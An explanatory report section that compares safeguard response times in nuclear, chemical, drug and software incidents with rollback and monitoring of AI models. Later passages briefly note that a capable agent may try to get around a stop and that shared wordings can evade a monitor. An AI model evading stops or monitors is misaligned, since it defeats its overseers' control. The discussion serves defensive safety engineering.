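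Nuclear, chemical and car engineers credit a safeguard with reducing risk only when it can finish responding within the time the hazard allows, and they expect tests or operating records to show that it can. Nuclear analysts accept a probability that it will finish in time, while chemical and car engineers usually set a time limit that it has to meet.

A developer can support a modest claim about rollback reliability with a manageable number of drills. If a rollback team stops the system in time in 29 out of 29 realistic drills, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the developer would need 299 successes in a row. The drills have to resemble real incidents, and a team that knows a drill is coming will probably respond faster.

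The older industries' numbers are still imprecise despite long experience. Bridges and colleagues think that most figures in a layer of protection analysis could be wrong by a factor of ten. They also expect the errors to go in the same direction, because the same managers are responsible for maintaining every layer. As a warning, they note that nuclear plants were predicted to have one core meltdown per million reactor-years, but five published meltdowns occurred in about 9,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because the record covers reactors worldwide, including designs that the American calculations didn't cover. The US regulator's own benchmark is also less strict, at one per 10,000 reactor-years, but the recorded rate is still more than five times that.

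### Medicines withdrawn after years of use

Records of real product withdrawals, rather than drills, show how long the whole process takes. The largest set covers medicines. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013.

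| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The middle row covers the time regulators and manufacturers took to decide on a withdrawal and carry it out. For the middle half of the drugs, this took between one and 15 years. The first report appeared sooner for newer drugs, but drugs that were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

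Some of that delay was reasonable, because a single report may be a coincidence and withdrawing a useful drug harms the patients who need it. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, so regulators often acted without waiting for a formal study. The data leave out harmful drugs that stayed on the market. A drug launched in 2000 could appear only if it was withdrawn within 13 years, so the intervals for recent drugs look shorter than they may turn out to be.

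A drug's first withdrawal rarely ended the harm. Only 43 of the drugs (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. For patients in countries where a drug stayed on sale after its first withdrawal, W was longer than the table shows.

Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on how many patients the drugs harmed, but such a figure exists for rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The harm curve was probably close to steady, since each month of use added more cases, although the rate would have followed sales. Spread evenly over 64 months, the estimate comes to about 1,400 to 2,200 cases a month.

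A large trial published in November 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug might be protecting the heart. If cases were spread evenly over rofecoxib's time on the market, withdrawing it at the end of 2000 would have prevented about 70% of them. Most of the harm therefore came after the first strong warning, while people disagreed about what the trial result meant.

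Harm follows a different curve for other drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues count 61 drugs withdrawn because of a cancer risk. Cancer can appear years after the last dose, so when these drugs were withdrawn, some of their harm would already have been unavoidable but not yet visible.

### A software update and a trading system

Software companies can withdraw a product much faster, but a fast withdrawal doesn't always prevent much of the harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and reverted it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Many stayed down until somebody repaired them by hand, which took days for some.

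For machines that were switched on, the harm was set in motion early, because a computer that had installed CrowdStrike's update could crash before it received the correction. The downtime came later. If affected machines were down for three days on average, less than 2% of that downtime would have occurred by the time CrowdStrike reverted the update. An estimate that counted only the downtime up to then would imply that the rollback prevented more than 98% of the harm, even though it did nothing to restart machines that had already crashed.

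Reversing the faulty update protected computers that had not yet connected. The update went out shortly after midnight on the US East Coast, when many office computers would have been off, so the reversal may have prevented substantial harm. Calculating how much would require an estimate of how many more machines would otherwise have installed the update. Sending the update to 1% of customers first would have reduced the harm even without a faster reversal, because most machines would never have received it.

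Knight Capital's trading failure of August 1, 2012, shows how a rollback can make things worse. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the firm had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where an obsolete program began sending millions of unintended orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the obsolete program on those as well.

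The failure lasted about 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Losses probably accelerated after the attempted rollback. If the errors would otherwise have continued at the same rate until the market closed, stopping them after 45 of the day's 390 minutes prevented 88% of the potential loss, but the loss that did occur still nearly bankrupted the firm.

Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them. They ended the detection delay only if someone could reasonably have been expected to read them. An auditor applying the protection-layer tests would have raised this question before the accident.

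Restoring an old AI model carries a similar risk, because it may lack safeguards the developer has added since, or may not work properly with newer tools. The developer should therefore test the old model in the current system before restoring it, and keep a way to shut the service down if it fails too.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Developers who host their AI models centrally can cut off every user at once. Unlike drug companies, they don't have to persuade dozens of national regulators or retrieve a product from people's homes. So the withdrawal time, W, for a hosted model should be closer to CrowdStrike's 78 minutes than to the years it took to withdraw drugs.

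The advantage is smaller for AI agents. Perez groups stopping problems by how control is divided. The groups range from an escalator with a single button, through a chemical plant that has to shut down in sequence and a railway where stopping one train affects others, to agents spread over many systems. Stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Valves and brakes can fail too, but a capable agent may also try to get around the stop.

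The engineering rules are harder to apply to AI because it lacks failure records. The Dresden estimate drew on years of outages at many plants, and no comparable set of AI rollbacks exists. Bridges and colleagues argue that a company should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, and estimate that their own industry reports about two. AI developers could start building such a record by logging every alert that nearly went unanswered and every rollback that nearly failed, even when nobody was harmed.

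AI hazards also change faster than those in a fuel depot. How fast a tank can fill depends on its pumps and pipes, so the time available to respond stays the same until someone changes them. If one model needs four hours to carry out an attack and its successor needs one, a two-hour response that was fast enough for the first model is too slow for the second. Earlier drills may also stop being relevant. At one drill a week, 29 drills take more than six months, but Barrett and colleagues' trial safety case for an AI agent is valid for only three months.

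Misuse is harder still to fit into the rules, because safety engineers usually treat failure on demand as random. Suppose a developer can stop an attack within an hour on weekdays but takes 12 hours at weekends. If accidents happened at random times, two in seven would get the slow response, but an attacker who knew the schedule could always strike at a weekend. A monitor that misses 10% of ordinary harmful requests may likewise miss nearly all of them once people share a wording that evades it. Drills with ordinary requests would not reveal this, so a developer needs testers who try to defeat the response.

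A widely used model can also receive harmful requests every hour, while an alarm in a chemical plant may go years without a real emergency. Bridges and colleagues explain that when demands on a safeguard come much more often than tests, accidents occur about as often as the safeguard breaks, because a demand soon follows each failure. In their example, a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.01 is tested once a year and faces ten demands a year. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of demands predicts an accident every ten years, but one every 50 years is a better estimate because the safeguard breaks only that often.

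This correction is good news for a chemical plant, because the accident reveals the broken safeguard and staff repair it. But a broken AI monitor may go unnoticed, as Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters did for 11 months. A developer therefore also has to estimate how long its monitoring could be down before anyone noticed. The developer could shorten that time by sending the monitor a known harmful request every hour and checking that it raises an alert.
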